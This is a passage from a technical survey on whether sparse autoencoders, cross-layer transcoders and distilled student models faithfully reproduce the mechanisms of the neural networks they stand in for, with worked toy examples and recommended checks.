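A copy can even lower the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that, for each token, copies only the layer whose activation matters most for the prediction. Substituting the copy in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the loss by 0.20, but the KL divergence from the original model was 495 on the paper's scale, against 109 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. When they retrained the decoder to match the original's output probabilities, the divergence fell to 98 and the loss rose to 0.07 above the original's, so the improvement had come from the mismatch. Zeng and colleagues regard the high divergence as a sign of sharper predictions, not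 of a bad copy. But sharper predictions are still a difference from the original model that an explanation based on the copy would leave out.

Explained variance measures the size of the copying error but not its direction, which also matters. Suppose later layers respond to only 10 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. A random error would put about 1.3% of its squared length into those 10 directions, but a systematic error of the same size could put all of it there.

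In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared sparse autoencoder reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed GPT-2 small's predictions much more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Most of the gap disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim instead took the direction of the error from the difference between two real activations, or from random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. The remaining gap varied considerably between layers and was almost zero at layer 6.

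So the copying error in GPT-2 small is not unusually harmful for an error that resembles real variation in the activations. An error of this kind can still remove or distort information that the model uses. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives other evidence that the error has structure. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. Larger autoencoders also mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones.

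This matters most for rare features. In the synthetic tests, the autoencoders mostly recovered common features and missed rare ones. A feature that is active once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average loss, but it might be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

Training an autoencoder to preserve the model's output does not fully solve the problem. *End-to-end* autoencoders keep the KL divergence from the original output low, but their reconstruction error is large. Lee and Heimersheim note that the reconstructed activations might produce the right output by a different path through the later layers. They also found that the directions in these dictionaries did not affect GPT-2's output more than the directions in ordinary dictionaries.

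### The order of checks

A random control should come first because it shows which scores are informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings as the new dictionary, using several seeds where possible, and comparing each score separately. For claims that the features reflect what the model learned, a copy of the model with random weights is another useful control.

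The next check is to train the same design on synthetic activations with known features. A design that fails to recover those features, even with the right number of latents, needs other evidence before anyone trusts it on a language model. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because TopK recovered the synthetic features best, yet its frozen versions were competitive with the trained one on Gemma-2-2B.

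The researcher should replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and record the KL divergence between the original and new outputs for each input, not just the average loss. The inputs with the largest divergence may have something in common, such as a rare topic or a language that the dictionary covers poorly. To get a baseline for each layer, the researcher can shift the activations as far as the reconstructions do, but in a realistic direction, such as the difference between two real activations.

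Interventions on single features come last because they take the most work. To test latent $j$ without also introducing the copying error, the researcher can leave the original activation in place and change only that latent's contribution:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (z_j^{\text{new}} - z_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction in the decoder. The researcher predicts how the output should change, then compares the result with changes of the same size in other directions. The choice of those directions matters here too. In GPT-2 small, the directions from every dictionary that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than fully random ones, but only some had more effect than realistic mixtures of activations.

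Features that behave as predicted when changed one at a time may not do so when changed together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six sparse autoencoders at one location in Gemma-3 1B. How accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations had almost no correlation with how reliably its features' separate effects predicted the direction of their combined effect. Anyone who explains an answer using several features therefore has to test changing them together as well as separately.

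## Judging a transcoder that replaces part of the model

A sparse autoencoder copies a vector that the model has already computed, whereas a transcoder has to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. If the layer returns the absolute value of a number, a transcoder could calculate that value, or it could store the answers for the most common inputs. Its predictions on those inputs would be equally good either way.

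### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same encoder and decoder equations as for an autoencoder. To set most entries to zero, they use $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, which is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. They train the transcoder to minimise $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-T(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $z$ is the list of feature activations and $T(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction.

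The main attraction of a transcoder is that it makes connections between features easy to trace. At a given token, feature $i$ in one layer contributes $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$ directly to feature $j$ in a later layer, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The decoder vector $d_i$ is what the first feature adds to the output, and the encoder vector $e_j$ is the input pattern that activates the second. The product $d_i\cdot e_j$ is the same for every input. With autoencoders, the path from one feature to the next runs through the layer's own neurons, so the connection's strength changes with the input.

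The usual evidence for transcoders comes from loss and interpretability scores. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that substituting a sparse autoencoder into Gemma 2 2B raised the loss by 1.60%, while substituting a transcoder with an extra linear connection from input to output raised it by 0.53%. The transcoder's features also scored higher on automated interpretability. Neither measure tests whether the transcoder computes the output in the same way as the layer it replaces.

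In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$. Replacing every MLP output with its prediction, while leaving the attention layers in place, produces a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, since the test included only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

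To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the transcoder's prediction errors back in and froze the attention patterns. This corrected model matches the original's output exactly because they built it to do so, so the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. They therefore changed features in the corrected model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

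### A feature that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the correct mechanism is known. The true layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate, using two ReLU units per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same two units per coordinate.

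Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and the transcoder learned a new feature for it:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the repeated input gives $p\cdot x = 3$, so the feature activates at 1 and outputs $p$, the correct output. It activates only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which seldom happens by chance. The ordinary features for those three coordinates had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$. The true layer has no unit specific to $p$, so the transcoder had memorised $p$ when the layer had not.

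This feature is worth learning only if an input recurs in the data and training rewards sparsity. Handling $p$ with the true mechanism takes three active features, while the memorised answer takes one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, memorising it saves an average of 0.1 active features per input. Doubling either the repetition or the sparsity penalty doubles the benefit, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two determines whether such features form. Without a penalty, memorising has no benefit, and for a rare input the benefit is too small to justify distorting the features that other inputs need.

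A memorising feature would be correct if the original model had memorised the same input, as language models do with some texts. Finding one in a transcoder is a reason to examine the original model, but doesn't by itself prove a mismatch. Olah also points out that having to match the true values after every layer limits how far a transcoder can diverge. Two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program. But the toy model shows that the computation can differ even within a single layer.

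### Matching the Jacobian

The memorised answer becomes wrong as soon as the input moves away from $p$. If the input's first coordinate falls to 0.9, the true layer returns (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three coordinates. The memorising feature with the weights above activates at 0.9, so it returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A layer's *Jacobian* is the matrix that records how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

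$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output of the true layer depends only on its own input, while each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. Olah's remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two Jacobians, $\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_T\|_F^2$. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

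Computing these matrices in full would be very expensive. In GPT-2 small, each would have 768 × 768 entries, and every token has its own pair. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, because

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_T\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_T v\|^2,$$

where $K$ depends on how the random vectors are scaled. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $K$ is 1. In the example, (1, 1, 1) and its negative each give 12, and the other six possible vectors each give 4. The average over all eight is 6, as it should be. The products can be calculated by backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in training, without ever constructing the matrices.

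In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the ordinary features for the three coordinates were still slightly rotated. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not present Jacobian matching as an ideal solution.

A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x = 1$, but its slope there is 100. Features like this can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to an L1 penalty, which depends on the size of the activations. Olah used a tanh-based penalty that comes closer to counting active features, which reduces the advantage of keeping activations small. Another option is to penalise the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

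A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. Researchers believe that language models use *superposition*, representing more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. If an active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that matched all ten singular values would reproduce this interference as if it were part of the computation. Nobody has established how close the match should be.

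### Jacobians in language models

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, used cosine similarity to compare the Jacobians of layers in the 18-layer model with those of their replacements. For transcoders, the similarity appeared to fall as the dictionaries grew. Some of the mismatch arises because a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian that is a sum of at most 50 simple components, whereas the layer's Jacobian can have many more.

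In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined which features account for a transcoder's Jacobian similarity to the original MLP. They defined a *neuron feature* as one whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

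The structural limit cannot fully explain this. In late layers, keeping only the original layer's most active neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did with the same number of active units. But a Jacobian describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the other features match the model under larger interventions.

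They also found that a closer copy of a layer's output does not always make a better replacement. They kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This version had a larger reconstruction error than the transcoders, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's. The comparison favors the neurons somewhat, because the linear map's training objective included those predictions, while a standard transcoder's includes only reconstruction and sparsity.

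In a test where the correct units were known, a transcoder recovered them better than an autoencoder did. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories with only eight MLP neurons active at a time in each layer. They then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with only 1% error, even though its features matched the underlying neurons imperfectly.

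### Two steps collapsed into one

Cross-layer transcoders can also fail because an early feature can write the result of a later step. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version showed none of these interactions and gave a shorter explanation. On an example of this type, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model uses those interactions, the shorter explanation is wrong.

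*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network whose steps are known because the weights of its two MLP layers were set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons, $e$ to $h$, that detect whether the inputs in each pair differ and, if so, which one is true. The second layer has one neuron, $i$, that combines their outputs.

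| Neuron | True case: a=1, b=−1, c=1, d=−1 | False case: a=1, b=−1, c=1, d=1 |
|---|---|---|
| $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$ | 1 | 0 |

In the true case, both pairs differ, so the second layer receives a total of 2 and outputs 1. In the false case, only the first pair differs, so the total is 1 and the output is 0.

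A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with enough sparsity pressure, reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Only eight of its first-layer features were ever active, and they formed a lookup table. Four represented the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each detected a pair whose inputs were equal and cancelled the outputs that would have been wrong.

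In the true case from the table, a single feature therefore supplies $e$, $g$ and $i$ directly from the four inputs. In the false case, two or three features are active and their contributions to $i$ cancel. The original network computes $i$ from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, but the transcoder computes it directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The second layer of a per-layer transcoder trained on the same data read from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original network does. Both transcoders reconstructed everything perfectly, so reconstruction error could not distinguish them.

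### Why extra decoders cost little

A sparsity penalty charges for active features, and a feature that is already active can write to another layer at little or no extra cost. In a TopK design, which fixes the number of active features, the extra decoder vector is free. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does depend on the decoder vectors, but it joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end and measures the length of the result:

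$$\lambda\,\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i\right).$$

Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and sixteen have a joint length of only 4. The tanh function also flattens as its input grows. With $c$ and $a_i$ equal to 1, and leaving out the constant $\lambda$, the penalty is $\tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$ for one feature that writes to two layers and $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ for two separate features. If one early feature can supply both outputs, training favors it over a pair of features that would show the intermediate step.

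The lookup-table shortcut may need many more features than a step-by-step computation. The Boolean task has two pairs of inputs and only four true combinations. With ten pairs, 21 neurons would still be enough to compute the answer in two steps, but the same kind of table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases. The researchers acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible in larger problems, so we can't tell from the toy model how often a transcoder for a language model would use this shortcut.

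### Concentration in early layers

If cross-layer transcoders tend to use this shortcut, their activity should be concentrated in early layers. In a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained under matched conditions had a similar number in every layer. Because the training conditions matched, the difference is unlikely to come from GPT-2 small's activations themselves.

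The researchers also traced which layers contributed to the top prediction of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is weaker because it used published transcoders from different developers, so other differences in training may partly explain the result.

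The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one that promotes forms of the word "sell" and one that promotes present-tense verbs. Weakening the present-tense features changed the prediction to "selling". The same features affected the verb form in an invented licence, and they responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs but to none of 20 control prompts.

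The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder. Its circuit ran mostly from features for individual words in the first two layers to the output, which suggests pure memorisation. The per-layer circuit suggests that Gemma uses what it learned about verbs in general and adds a correction for this particular text. The two circuits would lead to different predictions of how Gemma would complete a slightly different licence.

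Steering shows that the direction of the verb features can influence Gemma's output, but the researchers still call the evidence from language models indirect. Nobody knows the correct circuit for this prompt, so the cross-layer transcoder could be right, and the intermediate step in the per-layer one could be an artifact. A faithful cross-layer transcoder could also show early concentration. These transcoders are designed for cases where several layers build up the same feature together, and a faithful one would represent such a feature once, at the layer where it begins.

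Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in two other cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93. They consider this result preliminary too. A feature that several layers compute together might not resemble any single neuron.

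### Objections to the Boolean model

When the researchers posted their findings online, one reader asked them to show inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder gives the wrong output. The reader thought an unfaithful mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that such a test would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two circuits can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently, as with the two sorting programs.

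Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the Boolean function, and asked why it matters which circuit the transcoder shows. Lange replied that the original network uses two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to reveal how the original solves the task. This is a good answer for anyone who uses the transcoder as an explanation.

The same reader found the licence example less convincing because it might only mean that this transcoder had missed one feature. Lange replied that the sparsity penalty systematically encourages such omissions. The Boolean model supports that argument, but a single example from a language model can't show how common the omissions are. Lange said the group was working on more examples.

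The researchers' favored remedy is to penalize the sum of the individual lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to sixteen layers incurs about sixteen times the penalty of writing to one, but they had not tested it. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. That result casts some doubt on the joint length as the main cause, though the flattening of the tanh function could still mean that additional decoders add little to the penalty.

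### Checks for a transcoder

A researcher with a cross-layer transcoder should first train per-layer transcoders on the same data and compare the number of active features in each layer, then compare the circuits that the two versions give for the same prompt. Task accuracy can't replace these comparisons. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds gave very similar accuracy when they replaced MLP layers in a vision model. A disagreement between the circuits identifies a step to test in the original model, but it doesn't show which circuit is right.

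That test is to ablate the step that one of the proxies skips. In the Boolean network, this means blocking the second layer from reading $e$ through $h$. The original then computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ for every input and can no longer recognise a true case. The cross-layer transcoder still gives the right answer, because its first-layer features write $i$ directly. If two layers were only building up the same feature together, breaking the connection between them should leave the behaviour largely intact. In a language model, removing only what the later layer receives from the earlier one is therefore better than ablating a whole neuron, which may have other uses.

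Mixing original and proxy layers can also reveal hidden differences. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this with transcoders trained to imitate a reasoning model. If later proxy layers only work because they compensate for the errors of earlier ones, putting original layers between them should make the output worse. Removing a training term called the bridging loss moved the mixed models' outputs substantially further from the original's, but the reconstruction error in the internal states stayed low and so didn't reveal the problem.

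Finally, the researcher should test inputs unlike those in the transcoder's training data. In the Boolean network, changing $a$ from 1 to 2 in the false case raises $e$ to 2 and $i$ to 1, so the original gives the output for "true" even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. The 16 training inputs do not determine what a lookup table would do here. For a language model, slightly altered versions of often repeated texts, such as licences, are sensible tests because repetition encourages features that memorise the text.

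Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capital letters. Almost everything their method found on the scrambled words was prediction error, so they could not trace the refusal back to its source. Prediction errors on inputs like this are worth recording separately.

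## Judging a distilled student model

A distilled student replaces the whole original model, not just one layer. Stanton and colleagues mention earlier work that distilled large networks into simpler, more readable ones, for example to explain medical diagnoses. Such an explanation depends on the student solving the task the way the teacher does, but standard distillation doesn't train the student to match the teacher's intermediate steps.

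### The distillation loss

For each training input, the teacher gives every possible answer a probability. The usual loss combines these probabilities with the correct label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log p_S(y)\big] + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the label. For a photograph labelled "wolf", they might show that "dog" is a much more plausible mistake than "bus".

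Developers often divide the teacher's and student's logits by a *temperature* $T$ before converting them to probabilities. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, and a temperature of 4 gives about 51%, 31% and 19%. A higher temperature therefore makes the student's training depend more on how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

At a temperature of 1, the loss trains the student towards a mixture of the label and the teacher's output, $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha p_T$. Suppose the teacher assigns 40% probability to the correct answer and 60% to a wrong one. The student's target for the correct answer is then 70% if $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 46% if $\alpha = 0.9$. In the second case, a student that fits its target perfectly will repeat the teacher's error.

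*Fidelity* is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. Researchers measure it by how often the two models' predictions agree, or by the KL divergence between their probabilities. A student that is more accurate than its teacher can't match it perfectly.

### Higher fidelity with lower accuracy

Distillation can produce a nearly exact copy. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, to about 85% accuracy on only 200 images of handwritten digits. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using up to 750,000 images. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images and was about as accurate.

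The result was different for ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Teacher and student again had the same architecture, so the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. As Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the distillation data, agreement between the two on test images rose but stayed below 80%. With little extra data the student was more accurate than its teacher, but its accuracy fell as agreement rose, and it lost this advantage.

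When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, accuracy rose slightly along with fidelity, because the ensemble was much more accurate than a single network. Whether fidelity and accuracy rise together depends on the teacher and the data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the improvement from distillation on small datasets, though fidelity never reached 100%. But in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), agreement was about the same for four pairs of image classifiers, and only some of the students became significantly more accurate.

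Stanton and colleagues tested two explanations for the low fidelity. One is that the distillation data did not determine the teacher's behaviour on other inputs. More varied data raised fidelity only a little. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best of many ways to distort or mix the training images gave 86% agreement between student and teacher, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature.

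The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that training failed to find a student that matches the teacher. A ResNet-56 student distilled on heavily distorted images agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of them. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% agreement on its distillation data after 300 training passes and 83% after 5,000.

A student with the teacher's weights would match it exactly, so a perfect solution existed. Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor match when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its training didn't help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights.

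In many cases, a control student distilled from an independent teacher agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as that teacher's own student did, so most of the agreement came from the students being good at the task.

### A teacher that knows nothing

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text to separate what the teacher contributes from other effects of distillation. In most of their experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture. They typically trained three teachers per task and ten students for each teacher and setting, with teacher weights $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

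They used two controls. One network started from the same weights as the teacher but saw the training data in a different order and learned only from the labels. The other was distilled from a *uniform teacher*, which gives every class the same probability on every input. The uniform teacher keeps the form of the loss but contains no information about the task. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, it changes the target for the correct class from 100% to 91% and for each other class from 0% to 1%. This is label smoothing, a standard way to stop networks from becoming overconfident.

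The table shows average accuracy for one teacher per task. For the real and uniform teachers, it shows accuracy at the best of the three weights. In the last row, the student was smaller than the teacher.

| Task | Labels only | Real teacher | Uniform teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet, distorted images | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
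| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| TinyShakespeare (text) | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

A gain in accuracy after distillation is poor evidence that the student learned anything specific from its teacher, because the uniform teacher gave the highest accuracy in five of the seven rows. The real teacher did better on Shakespeare and ImageNet. The weight $\alpha$ also matters, since accuracy with a uniform teacher on the distorted images fell to 40% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

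Distillation from a real teacher may also transfer little. The ordinary TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so its outputs were almost the same as the labels. Its students agreed with it on 84.9% of test images, compared with 84.7% for the network trained only on labels. When random distortions made training harder, the teacher classified 84% of its training images correctly. Its outputs then differed more from the labels, and distillation raised agreement from 80.4% to 86.4%.

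### Do students copy errors more than correct answers?

Mason-Williams and colleagues split the increase in agreement by whether the teacher was right. For a teacher $T$, student $S$ and control $C$, the gains are

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(S,T) - A_{\text{correct}}(C,T), \qquad \Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(S,T) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(C,T),$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is agreement on inputs the teacher gets right and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ is error agreement. They compared the students with the best control.

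For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the gain was about 10 points on the teacher's errors and just over 2 on its correct answers. For TinyImageNet, the gain on errors was about 0.2 points with the ordinary teacher. With the teacher trained on distorted images, it was 12 points, far more than the gain on correct answers. A higher temperature reduced both gains but did not remove the difference. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on errors disproportionately.

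But agreement on correct answers has much less room to rise than agreement on errors, because the control already learns most of the correct answers from the labels. For one of the teachers trained on distorted images, the published accuracies and disagreement rates imply that the control agreed with at least 85% of the teacher's correct answers and at most 73% of its errors. Agreement could therefore rise by at most 15 points on correct answers, while the room to rise on errors was at least 27 points.

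This ceiling could explain the whole difference. Suppose the control agreed with 91.5% of the teacher's correct answers and 60.8% of its errors, which is consistent with the published figures. If distillation removed 31% of the disagreements in each group, agreement would rise by 2.6 percentage points on correct answers and 12 on errors. These increases match the reported gain on errors and the overall rise in agreement.

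The main text of the study reports only the gains in agreement, not the starting levels, and does not correct for the ceiling. The study's explanation is that the loss pulls the student towards any wrong class to which the teacher gives some probability. This explains how errors can spread, but the same loss also pulls the student towards the teacher's correct answers. To test for a real asymmetry, researchers would have to report the agreement levels and compare the share of disagreements that distillation removes in each group.

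A large gain in error agreement doesn't mean the student reproduces most of the teacher's errors. A 12-point gain could be from 20% to 32% or from 80% to 92%. In the TinyImageNet example, the student's error agreement was between 62% and 81%, based on the published figures, so the student gave a different answer on at least 19% of the teacher's errors. The control's error agreement was at least 46%, even though it never saw the teacher's outputs.

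There is clearer evidence that a student can copy a particular error. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on a version of Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then counted its students' completions of "th" on clean text.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control trained on labels | 106 | 665 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
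| Student, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 436 | 344 |

The 106 cases in the controls probably come from words such as "that". The student did not copy the error when the weight on the teacher was low, but copied it almost completely when the weight was high.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models. The students took on some of the teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more than it added.

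### Accuracy and agreement in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether the students that perform best also match their teachers most closely. They used three methods to distill Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 models into smaller ones with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and evaluated the students on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's average score on mathematics by about 10%.

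For each task with a definite answer, they computed the rank correlation between the students' scores and their agreement with their teachers. It ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 on six mathematics tasks and from −0.32 to 0.21 on eight commonsense tasks. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The clearest was on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, where students with higher scores tended to agree less with their teachers.

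Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that teachers and students wrote out, using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. BLEU also correlated weakly with the students' scores, between −0.25 and 0.01 in mathematics. But similar wording is only indirect evidence about the computation inside a model, and the correlations combine students of different sizes with different teachers. The correlations show that accuracy is a poor way to choose the most faithful student, but they don't measure how faithful any particular student is.

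### What a student keeps, merges and drops

Comparing the internal mechanisms of the teacher and student gives more direct evidence. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12. The main task was to continue a series of numbers embedded in text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They ablated components one at a time, kept those whose ablation reduced the logit difference by at least 20%, and identified each attention head's role from the tokens it attended to.

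| Role of the head | Change when ablated, teacher | Change when ablated, student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | −28% | No counterpart found |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student kept three of the four roles but depended much more on each head. Someone who studied only the student would therefore overestimate how much losing one head damages the teacher.

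The student had also merged some MLP layers. Its layer 4 resembled both of the teacher's layers 9 and 10, which help compute the next number. Teacher layer 8, which slightly favored repeating the last number, had no clear counterpart in the student. An explanation based on the student would miss this source of error in the teacher.

Haskins and Adams also proposed a score for comparing models automatically. The influence $I(c)$ of a component is the drop in logit difference when it is ablated, divided by the largest drop for any component in that model. The method pairs each teacher component $c$ with the student component $c'$ whose activations are most similar, and averages over all pairs:

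$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c,\,c')\in M} S(c,c')\,\big(1-|I_T(c)-I_S(c')|\big),$$

where $M$ is the set of pairs and $S$ is the similarity of their activations. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.3 and 0.8 contributes $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

| Models and task | Alignment | Gap in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and its 4B student, numbers | 0.978 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, numbers | 0.945 | 2.20 |
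| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, indirect objects | 0.918 | 3.70 |
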